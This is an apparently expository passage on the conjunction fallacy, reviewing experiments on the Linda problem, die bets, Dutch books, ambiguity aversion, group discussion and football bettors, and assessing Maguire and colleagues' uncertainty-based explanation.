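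Words give an even clearer comparison because there is no person to picture. Hertwig and Gigerenzer again asked how many seven-letter words of each kind appear in four pages of a novel, or about 2,000 words. When separate groups answered, the average estimates were 425 for words ending in "ing" and 212 for words with "n" in sixth place, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in sixth place. When the same students answered both questions together, the averages were 282 and 457, and only 26% of them gave a higher number for "ing". Students who saw both questions could compare the two groups of words, though they knew no more about English words than students who saw one.

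### When people see only one of the two

If a question about frequencies fixes the model, it should also remove the effect in an indirect test, where each person judges only one of the two statements. The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman disagreed about this, so they designed three experiments together and asked Barbara Mellers to arbitrate. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports the results. Each group of students was given a different label and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted it. In two of the experiments, they also judged other categories, such as high school teachers or insurance people.

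| Label | With one other category | With no other category | With five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Kahneman had expected "and are" to produce the effect and Hertwig had not, and each prediction held under some conditions. When the students also judged other categories, the effect appeared with every wording in the table, though not with "feminists who are bank tellers", which averaged only 27.6 in the first experiment. When they judged a single label, the effect appeared only with "and".

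Hertwig pointed out that "and" can join two groups instead of picking out their overlap, as in "We invited friends and colleagues". In an earlier study in Munich, 30% of the people who judged "bank tellers and active feminists" asked the experimenter which meaning was intended. Anyone who took the phrase to cover all bank tellers and all feminists would be right to give a higher number. That could explain the middle column, but not the other two, where "and are" had much the same effect as "and".

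Kahneman's explanation is that listing other categories invites people to compare how well each one fits Linda, whereas people read a single label more carefully and notice that "and are" narrows the group. Hertwig points out that estimates for bank tellers fell from 21.4 to 14.3 when five categories were added to the page, while estimates for "and are" hardly moved, so the choice of categories may create or remove the effect. Under either explanation, the list on the page strongly affects the result. A theory based on whether the model is fixed doesn't explain why, since listing high school teachers and insurance people gives no information about how many bank tellers are feminists.

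### Watching simulated outcomes

People might also learn to avoid the effect by watching simulated outcomes. In *Experiencing simulated outcomes* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2010), participants with different amounts of statistical training answered seven well-known probability problems, including the Linda problem, with and without a simulation that showed outcomes one after another. The main result, which Maguire and colleagues cite in support of their own theory, was that even people with no training in statistics gave accurate answers after watching the outcomes. The work appeared in a journal the next year as *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2011).

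A simulation of Linda fixes a model, because someone has to decide how often the simulated women are bank tellers and how often they are feminists. But it also shows participants the conjunction rule, because at every stage it has produced at least as many bank tellers as feminist bank tellers, whatever probabilities the programmer chose. A participant may notice this after a handful of cases, while still having very little idea how common either group is. Practice and a clearer view of class inclusion therefore explain the improvement at least as well as a fixed model does.

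### Thirty bets on a die

In their second experiment, Maguire and colleagues adapted a bet that Tversky and Kahneman had used in 1983. They had 157 other Maynooth students bet on a simulated die, which the students knew had four green faces and two red ones. In each of 30 rounds, the students bet either that the second of two rolls would be red, or that the first would be green and the second red. They then saw both rolls and their score so far, so they could learn from the results. The experimenters promised extra course marks to the 20 best players.

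The share of students who bet on the conjunction fell from 61% in the first round to 29% by the end. Maguire and colleagues conclude that the students were unsure about the die at first and that the effect faded as they ran out of things to learn about it.

| Result of the two rolls | Probability | Bet on "red second" | Bet on "green first, red second" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, then red | 2/9 | Wins | Wins |
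| Red, then red | 1/9 | Wins | Loses |
| Any colour, then green | 2/3 | Loses | Loses |

No fact about the die could have made the conjunction the better bet, which is a problem for this explanation. Even if a student suspected that the die was loaded or that each roll affected the next, "red second" would still win whenever "green first, red second" did. The students needed to learn how the two bets were related, which they could have worked out before the first roll.

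The game was well suited to teaching them. When two reds come up in a row, someone who has just bet on the conjunction can hardly overlook that "red second" would have won. The chance of two reds in a row coming up at least once in 30 rounds is about 97%. The difference in total wins is easier to miss. Over 30 rounds, "red second" wins 10 times on average and the conjunction 6.7 times, but luck can shift either score by several wins.

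The students also had a good reason to pay attention. In the end, everyone with at least 11 correct bets received the extra marks. A student who always bet on "red second" had about a 42% chance of reaching that score, compared with 5% for one who always bet on the conjunction.

Playing may also have cleared up a misunderstanding. Seeing "red second" beside the option of green and then red, a student might have taken it to mean that the first roll would not be green. On that reading, the bet wins only on two reds in a row, which is half as likely as green and then red, so the conjunction would have been the sensible choice. The student would have learned what the bet meant the first time it paid out after a green roll.

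Maguire and colleagues also point out that the share of students reporting the highest confidence rose from 17% to 30%, which they take as a sign that the students knew they were learning. But the students were asked how confident they were that they were playing well, and someone who had just understood the bets would also give a higher answer.

The experiment had no control group, so it cannot separate learning about the die from learning about the bets. Maguire and colleagues accept that both their experiments are "mere sketches" that might fit other explanations. One group could have watched the die for 30 rounds before hearing about the bets. If doubts about the die cause the effect, those students should have started at around 29%, but if people have to discover how the bets are related, they should have started closer to 61%. Another group could have placed 30 bets without seeing any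 results, to test how much repeating the choice matters by itself.

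## What betting shows

In the die game, a bet on "green first, red second" can never win a round that a bet on "red second" loses. Bets on Linda have the same structure. Suppose a person can choose one of two free tickets, one that pays $10 if Linda is a bank teller and one that pays $10 if she is a bank teller and an active feminist. There are four possible cases, since she may or may not be a bank teller and may or may not be an active feminist, and in none of them does the second ticket pay when the first does not.

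| Linda is | Ticket on T pays | Ticket on T&F pays |
|---|---|---|
| A bank teller and an active feminist | $10 | $10 |
| A bank teller but not an active feminist | $10 | $0 |
| An active feminist but not a bank teller | $0 | $0 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

A ticket on T (Linda is a bank teller) pays more than a ticket on T&F (Linda is a bank teller and a feminist) if she is a bank teller but not a feminist, and the same otherwise. Decision theorists call this dominance. The argument doesn't use probabilities, so it holds however many models of Linda a reader has, and however much the two statements change the reader's picture of her.

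Dominance shows only that the ticket on T is at least as good as the ticket on T&F. Someone who is certain that Linda would still be a feminist if she worked in a bank loses nothing by choosing T&F. Most readers would lose a little. With equal weights on the settled and activist models, there is a 4.6% chance that Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist, so choosing the ticket on T&F costs 46 cents on average.

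### A guaranteed loss

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by the odds at which they would bet on it. Suppose a reader gives T&F a probability of 0.30 and T a probability of 0.20, and will buy or sell a ticket on either one, at 30 cents for T&F and 20 cents for T. Each ticket pays $1 if its statement is true. A trader sells the reader a ticket on T&F and buys a ticket on T from the reader. The reader is now 10 cents down and can't win it back, because whenever the T&F ticket pays the reader $1, T is also true and the reader owes the trader $1.

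| Linda is | Reader collects on T&F | Reader pays out on T | Reader's total, including the 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank teller and an active feminist | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| A bank teller but not an active feminist | $0 | $1 | −$1.10 |
| Not a bank teller | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for the person who accepts them all. Many philosophers take that loss as a sign that the beliefs behind the person's betting prices are inconsistent.

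However, people who think T&F more probable than T don't have to accept these prices. A cautious person may buy a ticket only at a very low price and sell one only at a very high price. If the reader will pay at most 5 cents for a ticket on T&F and wants at least 50 cents to sell one on T, the trader can't guarantee a profit. Refusing to trade at all also prevents a guaranteed profit, and Maguire's group chooses this option.

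### Refusing to bet

Maguire and colleagues accept in their 2018 article that a bet on a conjunction will never pay out as often as a bet on one of its parts. They reply that people bet only when they think everyone has the same information. Readers assume they don't know everything about Linda, and for all they know, the experimenters are her friends. So they wouldn't bet against the experimenters, and their judgements never cost them money.

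The trader in the example can make the two trades and be sure of a profit without knowing anything about Linda, because the reader's loss comes entirely from the reader's own prices. It is sensible to hesitate before betting against someone who may know the answer, but people do buy insurance from companies that understand the risks much better than they do, and they bet with bookmakers who employ experts.

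Maguire and colleagues add that, when information is unequal, the requirement to avoid a sure loss is "single-user", meaning that it applies only to observers who share the same uncertainty. But in a direct test, one person judges both T and T&F under the same uncertainty, so the requirement applies to them.

Suspicion is a reason to refuse both tickets if they cost money, but not if they are free, because the person then has nothing to lose. It is never a reason to choose the narrower ticket. Even if the experimenters have known Linda for years and know exactly where she works, the ticket on T still wins whenever the ticket on T&F does.

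According to Maguire and colleagues, people use subjective likelihood only "to make decisions for themselves", but such decisions can go wrong in the same way as bets. Suppose two travel policies cost the same, but one covers any cancelled flight and the other covers only cancellations caused by a strike. A traveller might choose the second because a strike is easy to imagine. If fog then closes the airport, the traveller will get nothing, even though nobody has tricked them.

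### When an offer is evidence

Unequal information can justify paying more for the narrower ticket in one situation. Suppose each ticket has a different seller, and either seller may know Linda. A seller who knows her offers a ticket only if it will lose, while a seller who doesn't know her offers it regardless. Before any offer, the reader gives T a probability of 0.20 and T&F a probability of 0.18.

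If there is a 50% chance that the person selling the ticket on T knows Linda, the offer should lower the probability of T to 0.11:

> (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.11

If there is only a 10% chance that the person selling the ticket on T&F knows her, that offer lowers the probability of T&F much less:

> (0.9 × 0.18) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.82) = 0.16

A reader who meets only one of these sellers could therefore reasonably pay up to 16 cents for a $1 ticket on T&F but only 11 cents for one on T. The two figures depend on different evidence, as they do when the reader treats statements as reports. If the reader meets both sellers, and whether one knows Linda has no bearing on whether the other does, the probabilities become 0.10 for T and 0.09 for T&F.

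In a direct test, the experimenter offers both tickets on the same page. A suspicious reader might infer something about Linda from the offer, but would have that information when valuing either ticket.

### Disliking unknown odds

Even people who don't suspect anyone may dislike bets with unknown odds. In the urn with thirty red marbles and sixty blue or yellow ones, many people would rather bet on red, whose chance is known, than on blue. This dislike might seem to favor betting on the conjunction, because in the settled and activist models the reader knows the probability of T&F more precisely (0.01 to 0.018) than that of T (0.02 to 0.10).

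In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a theory that allows for this kind of caution. A person works out the expected payoff of each option under every model they take seriously, and chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest. For the $10 tickets on Linda, the lowest expected payoff is 20 cents for T and 10 cents for T&F. As with lower probabilities, the figure for T can't be below the figure for T&F, whatever the set of models.

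This result follows from monotonicity, one of the conditions in their theory. If one option turns out at least as well as another in every possible situation, a person should like it at least as much. People can prefer red to blue in the urn without violating monotonicity, because each of those bets wins in cases where the other loses. Preferring T&F to T does violate it, because the ticket on T&F wins only when the ticket on T also wins.

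A stronger dislike of unknown odds can lead someone to prefer the conjunction, but only by breaking monotonicity. Suppose someone values a ticket by taking the middle of its range of probabilities and subtracting the full width of the range. T then scores 0.06 − 0.08 = −0.02, and T&F scores 0.014 − 0.008 = 0.006, so the conjunction wins. But the negative score means that this person would pay to avoid a ticket on T, even though the ticket is free and might win them $10. If they subtract only half the width, each ticket's score is its worst case, and T comes out ahead.

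### Ten dollars on Linda

Tversky and Kahneman gave 60 students the description of Linda and asked which statement they would bet on if they could win $10. Of these students, 56% chose the conjunction, compared with 85% of other students who were asked which statement was more probable. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that thinking about a bet leads people to consider when one bet would pay and the other wouldn't, which helps some of them notice that T is the better choice.

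The $10 was imaginary and the students risked nothing, so they had no reason to protect themselves against better-informed experimenters. The question also didn't contain the word "probable", so they couldn't have misunderstood that word. But students who read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist" would have seen two bets that could never both win, and would have been right to choose the feminist bank teller.

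Later experiments tried to rule this out. In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (2002), Sides, Osherson and colleagues used bets on unambiguous conjunctions. The effect was as common with bets as with the usual question about probability. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy* (2004), Bonini, Tentori and Osherson designed their bets to discourage people from reading "p" as "p and not q" and to make sure they read "p and q" as a real conjunction. People still often valued the conjunction too highly.

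Maguire and colleagues object that the questions in the experiment by Sides and colleagues were about leukaemia vaccines, cigarette taxes and jury selection, so ordinary participants would have felt that others knew more. They also doubt that any of the people who ranked the outcomes of Björn Borg's match would have felt able to bet on it. They may well be right about how these people felt, but not knowing much about vaccines or tennis is a reason to offer a low price for both tickets. People without expertise can still see that Borg can't lose the first set and win the match unless he loses the first set.

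### Twenty rolls of a die

The appeal to unequal information is least convincing for a die, which Maguire's group uses as its standard example of something nobody has privileged knowledge about. Tversky and Kahneman told 260 students that a die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times. Each student chose one of three sequences and would win $25 if it appeared on successive rolls, with real money at stake for 125 of them.

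| Sequence (G = green, R = red) | Chance of appearing in 20 rolls | Chosen by students playing for real money |
|---|---|---|
| RGRRR | 12.5% | 33% |
| GRGRRR | 8.1% | 65% |
| GRRRRR | 4.1% | 2% |

The most popular sequence is RGRRR with an extra green at the start, so it can't appear unless RGRRR does, even if the die is loaded. Choosing it cost the students about $1.10 on average. Real money made no clear difference, since 62% of those who only imagined playing chose the same sequence.

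The extra green makes the sequence look more like the product of a mostly green die, and 88% of another 50 students ranked it as the most representative of the three. In another imaginary bet, the extra green came at the end, so the longer sequence, RGRRRG, visibly began with the whole of the shorter one, RGRRR. Even so, 63% of 59 students preferred the longer sequence.

People find the rule easier to accept for a die than for Linda. Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 students two arguments, one that GRGRRR can never win when RGRRR loses and one that GRGRRR has more realistic proportions of red and green. The first persuaded 76%, but only 35% had chosen the corresponding argument about Linda. Maguire's group would expect this if people thought the rule applied to dice but not to people. But most of the students who bet without seeing the arguments chose the worse sequence, so their choices don't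 show that they were applying the rule to dice either.

### Rewards and discussion

Economists have asked whether the effect persists when people are paid for a correct answer or can discuss the problem with others. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the Linda problem to 361 students in California who were not studying psychology. Some received $2 whatever they answered, while the others were told that there was a correct answer and that they would earn $4 for choosing it. Some worked alone, and others discussed the problem in pairs or trios before giving their own answers.

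| | Chose the conjunction: $2 for any answer | Chose the conjunction: $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% (of 86 students) | 33% (of 94) |
| In pairs | 48% (of 56) | 13% (of 38) |
| In trios | 26% (of 39) | 10% (of 48) |

The $4 depended on the answer the experimenters had in mind, not on Linda's job, so it was not a bet on Linda. Hearing that there is a correct answer may also make the question sound like a logic problem. The fall from 58% to 33% could therefore come from harder thinking, a different understanding of the question, or both.

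The effect of discussion is more informative. Everyone in a trio had read the same description, so they couldn't learn anything new about Linda by talking. If their uncertainty about her had made the conjunction a reasonable choice, it should still have been reasonable afterwards.

Pressure to agree doesn't explain the change either. If 58% of students prefer the conjunction when answering alone, most members will prefer it in about 62% of randomly formed trios, so following the majority would have made it slightly more popular. But only 26% of the students in unrewarded trios chose it. This is much closer to the 20% we would expect if a single student who preferred "bank teller" always persuaded the other two. The students seem to have heard an argument they found convincing, which supports Tversky and Kahneman's view that many people who choose the conjunction will accept that it was a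 mistake.

Charness and colleagues also tried leaving the word "single" out of the description. Among unrewarded students working alone, 36% then chose the conjunction, compared with 58% when the word was included. Readers who don't know whether Linda is single have more to be unsure about, so uncertainty alone cannot explain the weaker effect. A more likely explanation is that Linda matched readers' idea of a feminist less closely without that word, since the Maynooth students thought she was more likely to be single when they knew she was a feminist.

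Charness and colleagues conclude that the effect is of no serious concern for economics. That seems too strong, because a third of the people working alone still chose the conjunction when offered a reward, as did about two thirds of Tversky and Kahneman's students with $25 at stake. But people often make important decisions after talking to others, and the experiment gives good reason to think this helps.

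### People who bet on football

Maguire and colleagues think the conjunction rule does apply to experienced gamblers' judgements, because after years of studying a sport these bettors assume they know as much about a match as anybody could. If familiarity with the sport removes the conjunction effect, regular bettors should show it less than other people.

Ordinary bets can't show whether bettors judge a conjunction more likely than one of its parts. As *How bookies make your money* explains, bookmakers offer bets on exact scores as well as on who will win. "Germany to win 1–0" is a narrower bet than "Germany to win", but it also pays more, so choosing it may not be a mistake. To look for the conjunction effect, researchers have to ask people how likely they think each bet is to succeed.

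Nilsson and Andersson (2010) did this with football results in *Making the seemingly impossible appear possible*. People judged an unlikely result, such as Stoke City beating Manchester United, to be more likely when it was combined with one or two likely ones, such as Liverpool beating Wigan, than on its own. Adding another unlikely result did not have this effect. Liverpool's match gives no information about Stoke's chances, so the effect is unlikely to come from people changing their view of Stoke. Averaging the probabilities would produce this pattern. But the sample was small, and participants bet only 1.8 times a month on average, so they may not have been the experts Maguire's group has in mind.

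In *Overconfidence bias and conjunction fallacy in predicting outcomes of football matches*, Erceg and Galic (2013) compared 67 men who bet frequently, most of them at least once a week, with 63 who bet a few times a year at most. The men judged 74 possible results of upcoming matches, and then 40 pairs of those results. Half of each group gave probabilities. The others imagined making the same bet 100 times and said how often it would win.

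| | Frequent bettors | Occasional bettors and non-bettors |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged more likely than one of their parts, using probabilities | 49% | 43% |
| Pairs judged more likely than one of their parts, using numbers out of 100 | 53% | 36% |
| Said their knowledge of European football was good or excellent | 93% | 32% |

The frequent bettors showed the effect more often, even though they knew more about football and predicted more results correctly. They were also older and less likely to have been to college, but allowing for these differences did not change the conclusion. Asking for numbers out of 100 made no reliable difference, which also counts against the idea that questions about frequencies fix the model.

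These were imaginary bets, and the men couldn't look back at their earlier answers when they judged the pairs. Some may have forgotten how likely they had thought a single result was, which would cause some accidental reversals. It is less clear why forgetting would affect the frequent bettors more. Maguire's group could still argue that a man who bets every week is not a professional, and that only professionals know enough for the rule to apply. But if the effect faded as people learned more about the sport, the frequent bettors should have shown it less than the other group, and they showed it more.
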